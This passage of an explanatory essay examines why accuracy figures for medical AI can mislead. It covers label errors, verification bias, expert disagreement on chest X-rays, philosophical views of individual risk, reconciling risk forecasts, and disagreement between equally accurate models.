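The system's errors are probably not independent of the labellers' errors. Developers usually train a system on labels produced in the same way as the test labels, so it can pick up the labellers' habits. Faint fractures are also hard for both people and machines to detect.

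Small label errors distort measured sensitivity more when a disease is rare. If 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the labels are right for 98% of the ill and 98% of the healthy, then the labels mark 49 ill patients and 19 healthy ones as ill. A system that diagnoses every patient correctly would flag only 49 of those 68, so its measured sensitivity would be 72% instead of 100%.

### Patients who never get the decisive test

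Some patients have no trustworthy label because they never had the test that would provide one. If doctors biopsy mainly the people a system has flagged, they will find its false alarms but few of its misses, a problem called verification bias.

The system from the first section flagged 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. If it runs on 10,000 patients, of whom 500 are ill, it flags 450 ill and 950 healthy people and misses the other 50 ill patients. Doctors then biopsy everyone it flagged and a random tenth of the others. Among the unflagged patients, they find 5 of the 50 missed cases and confirm that 855 people are healthy.

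A researcher who uses only the biopsied patients will find that the system caught 450 of 455 ill patients, a sensitivity of 99%, and cleared only 855 of 1,805 healthy patients, a specificity of 47%. The true figures are both 90%. If she counts everyone without a biopsy as healthy, the measured specificity returns to about 90%, but the sensitivity stays at 99%, and she wrongly counts 45 people with the disease as correctly cleared. If doctors had biopsied only flagged patients, the measured sensitivity would have been 100%, however many cases the system missed.

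In this example, the researcher can estimate the true sensitivity by multiplying the 5 missed cases by ten, because the doctors chose one in ten at random. The estimate will be rough because five is a small number. In real hospitals, doctors choose whom to biopsy because of a lump, a family history or a feeling that something is wrong, and a correction works only if the records contain those reasons. Missed cases that cause no symptoms are the least likely to get a biopsy, and they are also the ones for which a doctor has only the software to rely on.

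### When an expert scores no better than a coin

When experts often disagree about the labels, even a good doctor is unlikely to score well against them. Elangovan and colleagues use a simple model in which the reference answer is the majority opinion of a group of experts, and any other expert with the same training matches it with probability *p*, independently of the rest. If three out of five experts usually agree, *p* is 0.6, and a new expert will score 60% on average. Her chance of matching the majority on at least 80 of 100 cases is about 1 in 60,000. If nine out of ten usually agree, that chance rises to 99%.

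Someone who tosses a coin for each case scores 50% on average, whatever *p* is. As *p* falls towards 0.5, the expert's score also falls towards 50%, until the test can no longer distinguish the expert from someone guessing.

Elangovan and colleagues checked this on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford. Five radiologists had supplied the reference answers for 12 findings, and three others had read the same images. When all five agreed, the other three averaged 95% accuracy. When the five split three to two, the other three averaged 63%, close to the 60% the model predicts.

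The split images also hid real differences between radiologists and AI. The researchers measured these with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value in one number from 0 to 1. For an enlarged heart, the radiologists scored 0.68 over all images and Google's Gemini 3 scored 0.66, but the gap was 0.35 on images where the five radiologists had agreed. For tubes, pacemakers and other devices, the radiologists scored 0.98 on the unanimous images, more than 0.22 ahead of Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1. On the split images, the radiologists scored 0.72 and the AI models about 0.76. Someone who saw only the overall average, or only the split images, could easily conclude that the software reads X-rays as well as a radiologist.

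A second analysis, of about 200,000 German mammography screenings, adds less than it seems to. The researchers had no extra doctor to compare with the labels, so they drew one opinion at random from those that had produced each label. Where two doctors had disagreed and a third had decided, two of the three opinions matched the final label by definition. A random draw therefore matches the label two-thirds of the time in these cases, which is why the researchers report 67% accuracy.

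Even on the X-rays with three-to-two splits, real radiologists scored 63%, which is better than a coin flip. A coin flip is wrong half the time about whether a patient has pneumonia. Elangovan and colleagues write that it "cannot be wrong" when two doctors disagree about whether a patient has a disease, because it will match one of them, but matching a doctor doesn't make it right about the patient. An expert might be right far more often than a coin, but such a test can't show this because nobody has an answer that is better than the experts' opinions.

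They recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, especially when overall performance is below 80%. This helps anyone comparing a system with doctors, but it is less helpful to a clinician with a puzzling X-ray. The trustworthy figure comes from images that five radiologists found easy to interpret, and she probably wants a second opinion because her image is hard to interpret.

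### Is there a fact for the label to miss?

The arithmetic with 90% correct labels assumes that each patient has a right answer and that a label can get it wrong. That is true of fractures. If two radiologists disagree about whether a bone is broken, one of them is wrong, and a CT scan may show which.

The assumption is shakier for atypia or a borderline plasma cell. Gitau's view is that experts who disagree are applying different versions of one standard. This draws on Ludwik Fleck, who argued in 1935 that scientists produce facts within "thought collectives", communities that share training, instruments and unwritten standards. On this view, pooling labels from several hospitals mixes their local standards and hides the differences between them.

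In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) found that the labels behind AI tools' accuracy scores contained experts' final answers, or "know-what", but not their "know-how". A radiologist who is unsure can look at an older scan, phone the referring doctor or ask for another scan in three months, but the label "benign" records none of these steps. The researchers explain in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* that they spent 11 months observing managers at a large health care organization that was looking to buy AI. The managers ran pilot studies of five tools with impressive published results. As Högberg (2025) summarizes the study in *This ground truth is muddy anyway*, the managers wondered why the tools did not work as they had hoped. They examined the accuracy scores, then the labels behind them, and finally how their own experts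 worked.

This study covered one organization and five tools, so it can't show how often the problem occurs. Its criticism holds even if every scan has a definite answer, because a label from one quick reading is a poor substitute for the judgement a doctor reaches after several steps. People who build these systems seem to know this. Högberg interviewed 15 medical AI researchers and doctoral students in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands, who judged a set of labels partly by its age and the quality of the experts behind it.

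Starke and colleagues go further than Lebovitz and colleagues and question whether labels should aim to match a fact. Nobody knows the mechanism behind schizophrenia, and its diagnostic criteria have changed with each edition of the psychiatrists' manual. Starke and colleagues therefore turn to the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, who developed a version of the American pragmatist William James's view that an idea is true because it is useful. For Chang, a statement is true in a given situation if people need it for a coherent activity that achieves its aim. Medicine aims to make patients better, so Starke and colleagues would judge a system by whether its use leads to better treatment.

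One objection is that a false belief can be useful. A doctor who wrongly thinks that a patient has a bacterial infection may prescribe rest along with the antibiotic, and the rest may help. Starke and colleagues reply to the general worry that anything could count as true by quoting Chang, who says that people cannot succeed in the world "by decree, wishful thinking, or mere mutual agreement". That is fair, but judging success still depends on facts. Whether patients got better has a right answer, which somebody has to find out and record correctly.

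The pragmatist account seems most helpful for conditions like schizophrenia, where doctors have no independent check on the category and mostly want to know which treatment will work. It is much less attractive for a fracture, because a system that misses a fracture is wrong even if the bone heals on its own.

### Better labels and their limits

Gitau, like Cabitza and colleagues, wants developers to keep experts' disagreement in the data. With *soft labels*, a case in which three of five experts saw pneumonia is labeled "60% pneumonia" instead of "pneumonia". A system can then learn that the case was unclear, and testers can give partial credit.

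Partial credit can change a score a lot. Suppose experts split three to two on all 100 cases in a test, and a system matches the majority on 80 of them. Its ordinary score is 80%. If each match earns 0.6 points and each mismatch 0.4, its score is 56%, and a system that matched every majority would get only 60%. Elangovan and colleagues report that Stutz and colleagues found a similar effect in dermatology, where ignoring the uncertainty in the labels made models look better than they were.

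A soft label still only records experts' opinions, though. Three votes out of five for pneumonia don't mean that the patient has a 60% chance of having it, because all five experts may share a bias. And with only five votes, the share of the whole profession who would see pneumonia could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

Larger panels of experts help less on hard cases, where they are needed more. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 97% of the time. If each is right only 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%. If a sign is so subtle that each expert is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time, and adding more experts makes the label less accurate.

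Statistical methods try to improve on voting by giving more weight to better experts. The best known for medical images is STAPLE, which combines several doctors' outlines of an organ or tumour. It starts with a guess about how reliable each doctor is and uses it to estimate how likely each point in the image is to belong to the organ or tumour. It then compares each doctor's outline with that result, updates its estimate of the doctor's reliability, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

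*When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (He, 2026) tested this on artificial images for which the true outline was known. With seven or more simulated doctors, STAPLE gave almost the same result as counting votes with a lower threshold for inclusion. It did much worse than a simple majority vote on small structures. When the target filled 5% of the image, the overlap with the true outline was 0.28 for STAPLE and 0.84 for the majority vote, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper recommends majority voting for panels of up to ten. Real doctors may err in ways that the simulation leaves out, but STAPLE would still estimate each doctor's reliability only from agreement with the others, so one who is right when all the others are wrong would look like the least reliable of the group.

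Outcomes avoid that problem because they don't depend on a vote. A developer could train a model to predict whether the patient's bones weaken within three years, instead of asking haematologists whether a cell is a plasma cell. Cabitza and colleagues also recommend diagnoses from post-mortem examinations where they exist. But pathologists examine only some of the people who die, which brings back verification bias. Treatment can also prevent the predicted outcome, as with the stoma. A randomized trial might still show that patients live longer when haematologists use the software, even if the haematologists never agree on which cells to count. But a haematologist looking at a borderline cell would still have to decide whether to count it.

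## Does a single patient have a true risk that a model could get right?

Many medical AI systems give a probability instead of a diagnosis, and it is less clear what would make a probability right. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in the *New York Times* that she had chosen to have both breasts removed to prevent cancer. She carried a faulty BRCA1 gene, and her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, "although the risk is different in the case of each woman". Dawid (2018) points out in *On Individual Risk* that the figure seems to come from the website of Myriad Genetics, which gave a risk of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a BRCA1 or BRCA2 mutation. He asks whether Jolie was right to describe a group's figure as her own risk.

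We can't learn this from her later health, because the operation changed what would happen. Suppose another woman gets the same estimate and decides against surgery. If she develops cancer, that is consistent with an estimate of 87%, but also with 60% or 99%. If she doesn't, she may be one of the 13 in 100 who were expected to stay healthy. A single outcome can refute a probability only if that probability was 0% or 100%.

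We can still grade the estimate with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The 87% would score 0.02 if the woman got cancer and 0.76 if she didn't. But a reckless forecast of 100% would have scored better in the first case, and 0% would have scored better in the second, so we can learn very little from one woman's score about how good the estimate was.

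### One patient, many groups

Dawid considers the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. Sam's insurer could look up the death rate for men of his age, for smokers of his age, or for people who drink and exercise as much as he does. Sam belongs to all of these groups, and each has a different rate, so it is unclear which rate to use as his risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

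The narrowest group Sam belongs to has too few people to estimate a death rate. Suppose the insurer sorts a million records by yes-or-no facts. Ten facts produce 1,024 groups averaging about 980 people, which is enough to estimate a death rate. Twenty facts produce more than a million groups, averaging less than one person. With enough facts, Sam is the only person in his group, and nobody knows yet whether he will die this year.

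The insurer could use only the facts relevant to how long Sam will live. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, finds this circular, because it is unclear how to tell which evidence is relevant without already appealing to probabilities.

Sometimes neither group is narrower than the other. In another of Dawid's examples, a student called Karl might fail a statistics exam. His risk could be the share of his other exams that he has failed, or the share of other students who fail statistics. Both are sensible, but they will usually differ. Similarly, a doctor judging whether a patient will react badly to a drug could look at his reactions to other drugs or at other patients' reactions to this one.

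Dawid uses "deep" risk to mean the value the rate would settle on as the insurer added more facts about Sam, if it settled at all. That value would be Sam's real risk, but Dawid finds little evidence that it exists. Evidence would be hard to collect because the group shrinks with every added fact. Even for a coin toss, someone who knew enough about the thumb, the coin and the air might be able to predict the result, and the deep probability of heads would then be 0 or 1. Dawid doubts that anybody means "deep" so literally, but it is hard to say at what point they would stop adding facts.

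Putting a wide margin of error around the individual's figure doesn't help either. Hart, Michie and Cooke tried this in 2007 for predictions of violence, and illustrated it with a card game in which the player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. The player should win 75% of the time, but for a single deal they gave a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 99%. Dawid objects that the player's success rate on a single deal can only be 0% or 100%, so an interval like this doesn't usefully describe it.

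### Two good models, two different risks

In medicine, choosing a group often means choosing between risk models. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) describes a comparison by Lemeshow and colleagues of two models that predict death in intensive care, APACHE II and MPM II. Across 11,320 patients, the two models ranked patients and matched death rates about equally well, and their average predictions differed by only one percentage point. But the two predictions differed by 10 to 20 points for 19.1% of patients and by more than 20 points for another 19.8%. APACHE II uses 12 risk factors and MPM II uses 13, but they share only three: coma, creatinine (a measure of kidney function) and the oxygen level in the blood.

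Two models can give the same patient different risks and both match the death rates, with no arithmetical mistake in either. Suppose 40 of 100 patients will die, and a blood test would divide them into 50 patients with a death rate of 70% and 50 with a rate of 10%. A model that doesn't use the test gives every patient a 40% risk, which predicts 40 deaths. A model that uses the test gives the first group a 70% risk and the second a 10% risk, which predicts 35 + 5 = 40 deaths. A patient with a bad test result therefore has a 40% risk according to the first model and a 70% risk according to the second.

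Stern uses an even smaller example to show that equal performance doesn't imply agreement. Three of six patients will have an event such as a heart attack. A method divides the six into a high-risk group of three, two of whom will have the event, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom will. Nine different methods could do this, because the high-risk group can contain any two of the three patients who will have the event and any one of the three who won't (3 × 3 = 9). All nine methods perform identically, but no patient is in the same group every time. Each patient who will have the event is in the high-risk group under six of the nine methods, and each patient who won't is in it under three.

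Stern concludes that a risk always depends on the factors used to calculate it. He would like doctors to say "the probability of a heart attack given the Framingham risk factors" (a standard set that includes blood pressure and cholesterol) rather than "the probability of a heart attack". Lemeshow and colleagues thought that intensive care predictions could help plan trials or compare hospitals, but should not be used to decide an individual patient's care.

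The disagreement between APACHE II and MPM II doesn't alone prove that patients have no true risk. Both models might measure a real risk poorly, just as two thermometers can give different readings in the same room. Whether a patient has a true risk depends on what a probability is.

### What would make a single probability right?

Few people have a settled view on whether a single patient has a true risk. Dawid recounts a survey that asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain meant. Some thought it meant that three in ten meteorologists expected rain, and one woman in Amsterdam thought it was about how much rain would fall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* treats philosophers' theories as accounts of what makes probability statements true or false, and the main theories disagree about Jolie's case.

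On the frequency theory, a probability is the share of a group, or of a long series of trials, in which something happens. The 87% is right if about 87 of every 100 women with the mutation develop breast cancer by age 70. It is neither right nor wrong about Jolie, because one woman doesn't have a rate. Stern quotes the mathematician Richard von Mises, who called it "total nonsense" to give any particular value as an individual's risk. Dawid allows that a frequentist could apply a group's rate to one member if all members were alike in every relevant way, as tosses of the same coin may be, but patients never are.

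The propensity theory, which Karl Popper championed in 1959, treats a probability as a physical tendency of a particular situation, like arsenic's tendency to kill whoever swallows it. If the theory is right, Jolie had a true risk, and her doctors could have been wrong about it even if 87% was exactly right for the group. Most people probably mean this kind of risk when they ask for their own. But Dawid finds little guidance on how to measure a propensity other than from group rates. And if a patient's body and surroundings already determine what will happen to her, her propensity is 0 or 1, and 87% would be wrong for every woman given that figure.

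The third theory takes a probability to be a person's degree of belief, given what they know. A doctor whose probability is 87% would think 87 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the patient gets cancer. Two doctors who know different things can have different probabilities without either having made a mistake. A doctor can also adopt a group's rate more easily than on the frequency theory, because the patients don't have to be alike. She only needs to lack information that would lead her to give them different probabilities. Once she learns something about this patient, such as a strong family history, she has to reconsider whether to use the group's rate.

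This theory also suits cases in which the fact is already settled. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* gives the example of a coin that has landed but is still covered. The coin already has one side up, and the uncertainty is only in the person who can't see it. Similarly, the woman with the marked mammogram either has cancer now or doesn't. If software gives her a 20% chance of cancer, that figure can describe a group of similar women or the information in her images, but it is not a property of her body that the software could measure.

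The theory's weakness is that it allows a person to believe almost anything. Dawid, who leans towards it, would therefore test forecasters by comparing their probabilities with what happens to many people. If someone's forecasts pass enough of these tests, others have some reason to rely on that person's next forecast. Dawid would not judge forecasts by how close they are to people's objective individual risks, because he thinks "there are no such things!"

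### How many events, but not which

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, agrees that there are no true probabilities to discover, but his account doesn't rely on beliefs or bets. He treats every probability as the output of a prediction method, in which somebody chooses facts to represent the situation and then applies a rule that turns those facts into a number. Jolie's doctors presumably represented her as a woman with a particular mutation and looked up the rate for such women. Other doctors might have recorded more facts, or used a different table for the same facts, and arrived at a different number.

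Höltgen thinks Jolie was entitled to call the 87% her own risk, provided she understood that people had constructed it and that it depended on their method. He also denies that the reference class problem is really a problem. Different methods work well for different sets of patients, so people should choose a method according to the set they care about.

A method works well, in his sense, when its predictions are calibrated, meaning they add up to the number of events that occur. If five patients have risks of 90%, 60%, 30%, 10% and 10%, the sum is 2, so the predictions are calibrated if any two of the five have the event, even the two with 10% risks. A doctor can learn from calibrated predictions how many events to expect, but calibration doesn't show her which patients will have them.

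A calibrated forecast can be enough to choose well overall. In Höltgen's example, a person loses three units of happiness by getting caught in the rain without an umbrella and one unit by carrying an umbrella on a dry day. The best rule is to take an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 25%. On 100 days with a calibrated forecast of 30%, it rains on 30. Someone who always carries an umbrella on those days loses 70 units, and someone who never does loses 90. Always carrying one is therefore the better policy, even though on 70 of those days it would have been better to leave it at home.

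Höltgen concludes that people should justify policies rather than single actions. A clinic that offers preventive surgery to every woman whose estimated risk is above some level could defend the policy by the outcomes for the whole group, but it could not show that any particular woman needed the operation.

But each of these women decides only once, while a clinic sees hundreds of them. Höltgen admits that for a few grave decisions, such as choosing a breast cancer treatment, it is too much to assume that the predictions will be calibrated, and that more caution may be sensible. He still thinks that when a method has a good record, its prediction gives some reason to expect the event, and a higher prediction gives more reason. He also mentions the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who argued in 1878 that reasoning from probabilities over a limited number of trials requires people to care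 about the whole community and not only their own fate. That seems a lot to ask of a patient. A good policy is probably still her best guide, but she can follow it and have an operation she would never have needed.

### Making two models agree

Dawid showed in the 1980s that if two forecasters use the same information, and their forecasts match the outcomes in every subgroup that this information can define, their forecasts must eventually converge. So even if a risk depends on the method, two hospitals that meet these conditions can't, in theory, go on giving the same patients different risks forever. But convergence is guaranteed only over infinitely many cases. Changing the forecasts for any finite number of patients wouldn't affect it, so Dawid's result doesn't determine any one patient's risk.

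*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) presents a procedure that works with finite data. Two of the nine methods in Stern's example can illustrate this procedure if each of his six patients stands for 1,000 similar patients.

| Type of patient | Has the event? | Method A | Method B | Both, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 67% | 33% | 50% |
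| 2 | No | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| 3 | No | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | Yes | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | Yes | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| 6 | Yes | 33% | 67% | 50% |

The procedure first finds the patients for whom the two methods' risk estimates differ by more than a chosen amount, say 10 percentage points. In this example, they are the 4,000 patients of types 1, 2, 5 and 6. It then separates the patients to whom A gives the higher risk (types 1 and 5) from those to whom B does (types 2 and 6). One of the two groups must contain at least half of these patients, so it will be large whenever the methods differ on many patients.

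We can test both predictions for such a group against what happened to its patients. For types 1 and 5, A predicted a rate of 67% and B predicted 33%. Of these 2,000 patients, 1,000 had the event, which is 50%, so A was 17 points too high and B was 17 points too low. In general, if two average predictions for a group are at least 10 points apart, the observed rate must be at least 5 points away from one of them. We can check this by counting events, without knowing any patient's true risk.

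The procedure then corrects a method that was wrong by shifting all its predictions for that group by the size of the error. A's 67% for types 1 and 5 becomes 50%, which lowers A's overall Brier score by the group's share of the patients times the square of the error, or 1/3 × 0.167² ≈ 0.009. A and B still differ by 17 points for this group, so the procedure repeats the steps and corrects B, then does the same for types 2 and 6. After four corrections, the methods agree about everyone.

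With real models the process might take many more rounds, but it can't go on forever, because every correction lowers one model's Brier score by at least a fixed amount and the score can't go below zero. The process stops when the share of patients in dispute is smaller than a limit chosen at the start.

The same reasoning applies to the intensive care models. Their predictions differed by more than 20 points for about 2,240 patients, and one model must have given the higher risk for at least half of them, or about 1,120. For those patients, at least one model's average prediction was more than 10 points from the actual death rate, although the two models seemed about equally good overall. Stern is right that the usual checks gave no basis for choosing between them, but counting the deaths in that group would have shown that at least one model needed correcting.

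Both sides have to accept the procedure's corrections and the same data, which should be fresh cases that neither used to build a model. Roth and colleagues say that the procedure needs "a remarkably small amount of data", partly because the amount doesn't grow with the complexity of the models. That amount is small by the standards of theory, but the formula in their theorem requires over 200 million records to guarantee with 95% confidence that two models' predictions end up more than 10 percentage points apart for at most 10% of patients. This is a worst-case figure, and real models would probably need far fewer.

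### Agreement about a population, not the truth about a patient

This result is valuable to a hospital or an insurer. The reconciled models have better Brier scores than the originals and give nearly the same average risk for any large group of patients. Few patients' treatment would still depend on which model the hospital bought.

Roth and colleagues consider one of those few, whom they call Kasey. Two models might agree to within one percentage point for 99% of people, with Kasey among the other 1%. Because such people are few, a hospital could send their cases to a panel of experts or, where it is clear which prediction they would prefer, use that one. But Roth and colleagues acknowledge that they "can say nothing about Kasey's true individual probability".

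They also give no information about the true probability for a person in the 99%. In the table, both methods end up giving 67% to type 4 patients, all of whom have the event, and 33% to type 3 patients, none of whom do. The methods never disagreed about these patients, so nothing prompted a correction. Roth and colleagues warn that the process stops when the models agree, which may be "well before truth is attained". A third method that disagreed about types 3 and 4 could restart it.

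In this example, an ordinary check of everyone with a prediction of 67% would also have revealed the mistake. But some possibilities look the same in any amount of data. Roth and colleagues imagine that it rains on about half of all days. Every day might have a 50% chance of rain, or God might have chosen half of the days at random before time began and made rain certain on those and impossible on the rest. The weather records would look the same either way. Similarly, if half of a group of patients fall ill and nothing in their records distinguishes them from the others, we can't tell from the records whether each patient had a 50% risk or half were certain to fall ill all along.

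### If there is no true risk, what do accuracy figures miss?

A defender of accuracy metrics might reply that if individual patients don't have true risks, failing to reveal them is not a flaw in the metrics.

If Dawid and Höltgen are right, nature does not fix a true risk for each patient. A woman who objects that 87% was not her real risk would then be mistaken if she means that nature had fixed some other number which her doctors should have found. Someone who believes in propensities could still make that objection, but would struggle to say how anyone could check it.

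She would have a better case if the doctors had ignored something they knew. Dawid says that when more detailed information is available, people should use it instead of settling for a cruder average. If the blood test in the earlier example is in a patient's record and shows that he belongs to the group with a 70% death rate, he can fairly object to a model that gives him 40%. He doesn't have to claim that 70% is his true risk, since another test might change it again. (Dawid also accepts that it can be sensible to leave some details out, because the more detailed the information is, the harder it becomes to make forecasts that hold up.)

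The complaint is mostly about outcomes, though, and individual patients do have outcomes. When software misses a fracture, it is wrong about that patient under any theory of probability. The complaint would therefore stand even if individual risks did not exist.

A risk estimate can be sound even when the patient is misclassified. Suppose the ADNEX model gives a woman an 8% risk that her ovarian tumour is malignant. Her surgeon uses the common threshold of 10%, treats the tumour as benign and performs the smaller operation, and the laboratory then finds cancer. The 8% may have been as good an estimate as anyone could have made, because about 8 in 100 women with that estimate should turn out to have cancer. The surgeon may also have followed a sensible policy. But treating this woman's tumour as benign was still a mistake, and she may need a second operation.

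## How far do equally accurate models disagree about the same patient?

Another equally accurate model might have given the woman with the ovarian tumour a risk of 12% instead of 8%, and she would have had the right operation the first time. Researchers use the term *predictive multiplicity* for cases where equally accurate models give different outputs for the same patient. The intensive care models that Stern described disagreed partly because they used different risk factors, but models can disagree even when they use the same data about a patient.

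### 59,400 estimates for each woman

*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) compared the cancer risks that thousands of models predicted for the same 100 women. The women had all had surgery for an ovarian tumour in Leuven, Belgium, and their data had been set aside for this comparison. Every model used the same six facts: the woman's age, her blood level of the protein CA125, the tumour's size, how much of it was solid, whether it had small growths with blood flowing through them, and whether both ovaries had tumours.

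The researchers separate three reasons why such models might disagree. *Estimation uncertainty* exists because developers train a model on a limited number of patients, and a different sample from the same hospital would have produced a slightly different model. *Model uncertainty* exists because nobody knows the best way to build the model. One developer may choose logistic regression, which combines weighted risk factors in a formula, while another prefers a large collection of decision trees. *Applicability uncertainty* comes from differences between the places where people collect data and use the model. Hospitals measure tumours in different ways, skip different blood tests and see different mixes of patients. (Even the best possible model would leave some uncertainty, because two women with identical facts can have different outcomes.)

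To measure all three, they combined 33 ways of building a model, 6 ways of defining and filling in the data, and 3 hospitals as sources of training patients (Leuven, Rome and Malmö), which gave 594 scenarios. They trained 100 models for each scenario, each on a different random sample, for a total of 59,400. They did this with samples of 400, 2,000 and 10,000 patients. Each hospital had only about 1,000 real patients, so they used software to generate synthetic patients with similar characteristics.

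They then measured the spread of each woman's estimates as a 95% range, the distance between her highest and lowest estimates after removing the top and bottom 2.5%. They also counted how many models placed her on the opposite side of the 10% threshold from the majority, which would lead to the opposite decision about surgery.

| What varied | Training patients | Average 95% range | Models that would reverse the decision | Average AUROC |
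|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the training sample | 400 | 22 points | 6% | 0.92 |
| Only the training sample | 10,000 | 4 points | 1% | 0.93 |
| Everything | 400 | 46 points | 12% | 0.92 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 39 points | 11% | 0.93 |

A developer who had 10,000 patients and considered only the uncertainty from the training sample would think they knew each woman's risk to within a few percentage points. The other choices add far more uncertainty, and a larger sample barely reduces it. The range averaged 39 points over the 100 women, but it was only 6 points for one woman and 98 for another, almost the full scale from 0% to 100%.

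Barreñada and colleagues think they underestimated the uncertainty, partly because they never varied the six facts. But 39 points may be too high for *equally accurate* models, because individual models' AUROCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, even though the average hardly changed. One way of filling in missing CA125 values used the median for women with the same outcome, which a doctor can't do for a new patient.

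The supplementary results include a fairer comparison, between three logistic regression models that differ only in which hospital supplied the 10,000 training patients. Each had an AUROC of 0.92 or 0.93. The highest and lowest predictions for the same woman were 11 points apart on average, and on average 8% of models would reverse the decision. With three models, that share can only be zero or a third for any one woman, so an average of 8% means that one hospital's model disagreed with the other two about surgery for about a quarter of the women.

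Different malignancy rates in the training data explain part of that disagreement. About 50% of the training tumours from Rome were malignant, compared with 37% from Leuven and 23% from Malmö, so a model trained on the Rome data will tend to give higher risks. A hospital can reduce this problem by checking a model's calibration on its own patients and adjusting the predicted risks.

The use of synthetic patients is also a weakness. When the researchers repeated the work with samples of 400 real patients, the average range was again 46 points, but there weren't enough real patients to check the result for samples of 10,000.

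### Models that only look interchangeable

In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) used only real patients: 6,087 people with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. Of these, 19% had a clot. The researchers built five models from the same six facts about each person. Three models, two kinds of logistic regression and a neural network, each had an AUROC of 0.84.

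The researchers used a threshold of 2% for further investigation, because a missed clot can kill. For one patient, one logistic regression gave a risk of 2.8%, the other 1.1%, and the neural network 1.2%, so the choice of model would have determined whether doctors investigated further. For another patient, the five models gave risks from 3% to 37%, all above the threshold, so the advice would have been the same.

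These models were less equal than you would expect from their AUROCs. At the 2% threshold, one of the logistic regressions found 98% of the clots and the neural network only 82%. About 5% of the patients whose risk the network put below 2% had a clot, so its low estimates were too low. Yusufujiang and colleagues acknowledge that calibration explains some of the disagreement between their models. A hospital could discover this problem by counting clots among the patients the network rated as low risk.

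### When only the starting numbers differ

Better checks can't settle every disagreement between models. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 neural networks to classify abdominal CT scans, breast ultrasounds, eye scans, chest X-rays and images of blood cells. Training starts with a set of numbers and adjusts them until the network's outputs match the labels. Each set of 50 networks shared the same images, design and training procedure, and differed only in the random starting numbers in the last layer, which turns what the network has computed into a diagnosis.

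They measured agreement about each image by counting pairs. Fifty networks make 1,225 pairs. Suppose 45 networks classify an ultrasound as malignant and 5 as benign. Then 990 pairs agree on malignant and 10 on benign, so 1,000 pairs agree. Even with an even split, 600 pairs would agree, because there are only two possible answers. The measure, called adjusted pairwise prediction agreement, subtracts this minimum:

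(1,000 − 600) / (1,225 − 600) = 0.64

A score of 1 means that all 50 networks gave the same answer, and 0 means that they were as divided as possible.

The share of images with a score below 1 ranged from 1.2% for blood cells with one network design to 50% for breast ultrasounds with another. This measure is strict, because an image scores below 1 if even one of the 50 networks gives a different answer. A hospital installs only one network, so a more useful measure is how often a different set of random numbers would have changed that network's answer. Two networks chosen at random would give different answers for about 0.4% of the blood cells and 10.6% of the ultrasounds.

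These networks may not have been equally accurate. The ultrasound test had only 156 images, and the researchers' main criterion could not distinguish a network of one design that got 15 wrong from one that got 33 wrong. With so few images, that doesn't show the two are equally good. A second statistical test, which compared networks image by image, separated them better. On the abdominal scans, only 6 of 49 networks of one design were statistically indistinguishable from the best one. But a developer can't easily pick the best one in advance, because networks that did well on the images used for choosing between them often did worse on the final test images, and vice versa.

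Greater accuracy helps reduce disagreement. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a small network with a larger one, accuracy on the eye scans and ultrasounds rose by 4.4 points, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 10 and 13 points, respectively. On the X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate, and the networks disagreed on about as many images as before, though not all the same ones. For some patients about whom every small network had been right, the larger network's answer depended on its starting numbers.

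### Measuring instability before a model reaches patients

Developers could check for this kind of instability before releasing a model. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) proposes retraining a model many times and calculating two figures for each patient. The *empirical prediction interval width* is the width of the 95% range of the patient's estimated risks. The *empirical decision flip rate* is the share of pairs of retrained models that put the patient on opposite sides of the treatment threshold. If 30 of 100 models put a patient above the threshold and 70 below, 2,100 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, which is a flip rate of 42%.

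The researchers tested this on simulated patients, whose true risks they had set themselves. With 500 training patients, logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers were each right about 73% of the time. But for patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, the estimates from logistic regression spread over 26 percentage points, and those from the network over 49. With 5,000 training patients, the spread fell to 8 points for logistic regression and 15 for the network.

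When Miller and Blume kept the 500 training patients the same and changed only the random numbers used in training, the network's risk estimates for the same patient still spread over 14 points. Logistic regression with a standard fitting method gave the same estimate every time. Miller and Blume describe the effect of the random numbers as comparable to that of new training data. Here it is little more than a quarter as large (14 points compared with 49), but a doctor would still find it hard to justify to a patient.

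Among real patients from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments in which 7% of patients died within 30 days, the networks' estimates varied most for those at high risk. The threshold for action was about 7%, and these patients' estimates were usually well above it whichever network produced them, so the decision rarely changed.

Miller and Blume sensibly recommend choosing the more stable of two equally accurate models. But a hospital that buys finished software usually can't retrain it 100 times to measure its stability, so it would depend on the developer to do this and publish the results.

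### Errors that every model makes

Disagreement between models may be a warning, but models can also agree and all be wrong. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that all 50 networks misclassified. Such an image still gets the maximum agreement score of 1, because the score doesn't depend on the right answer.

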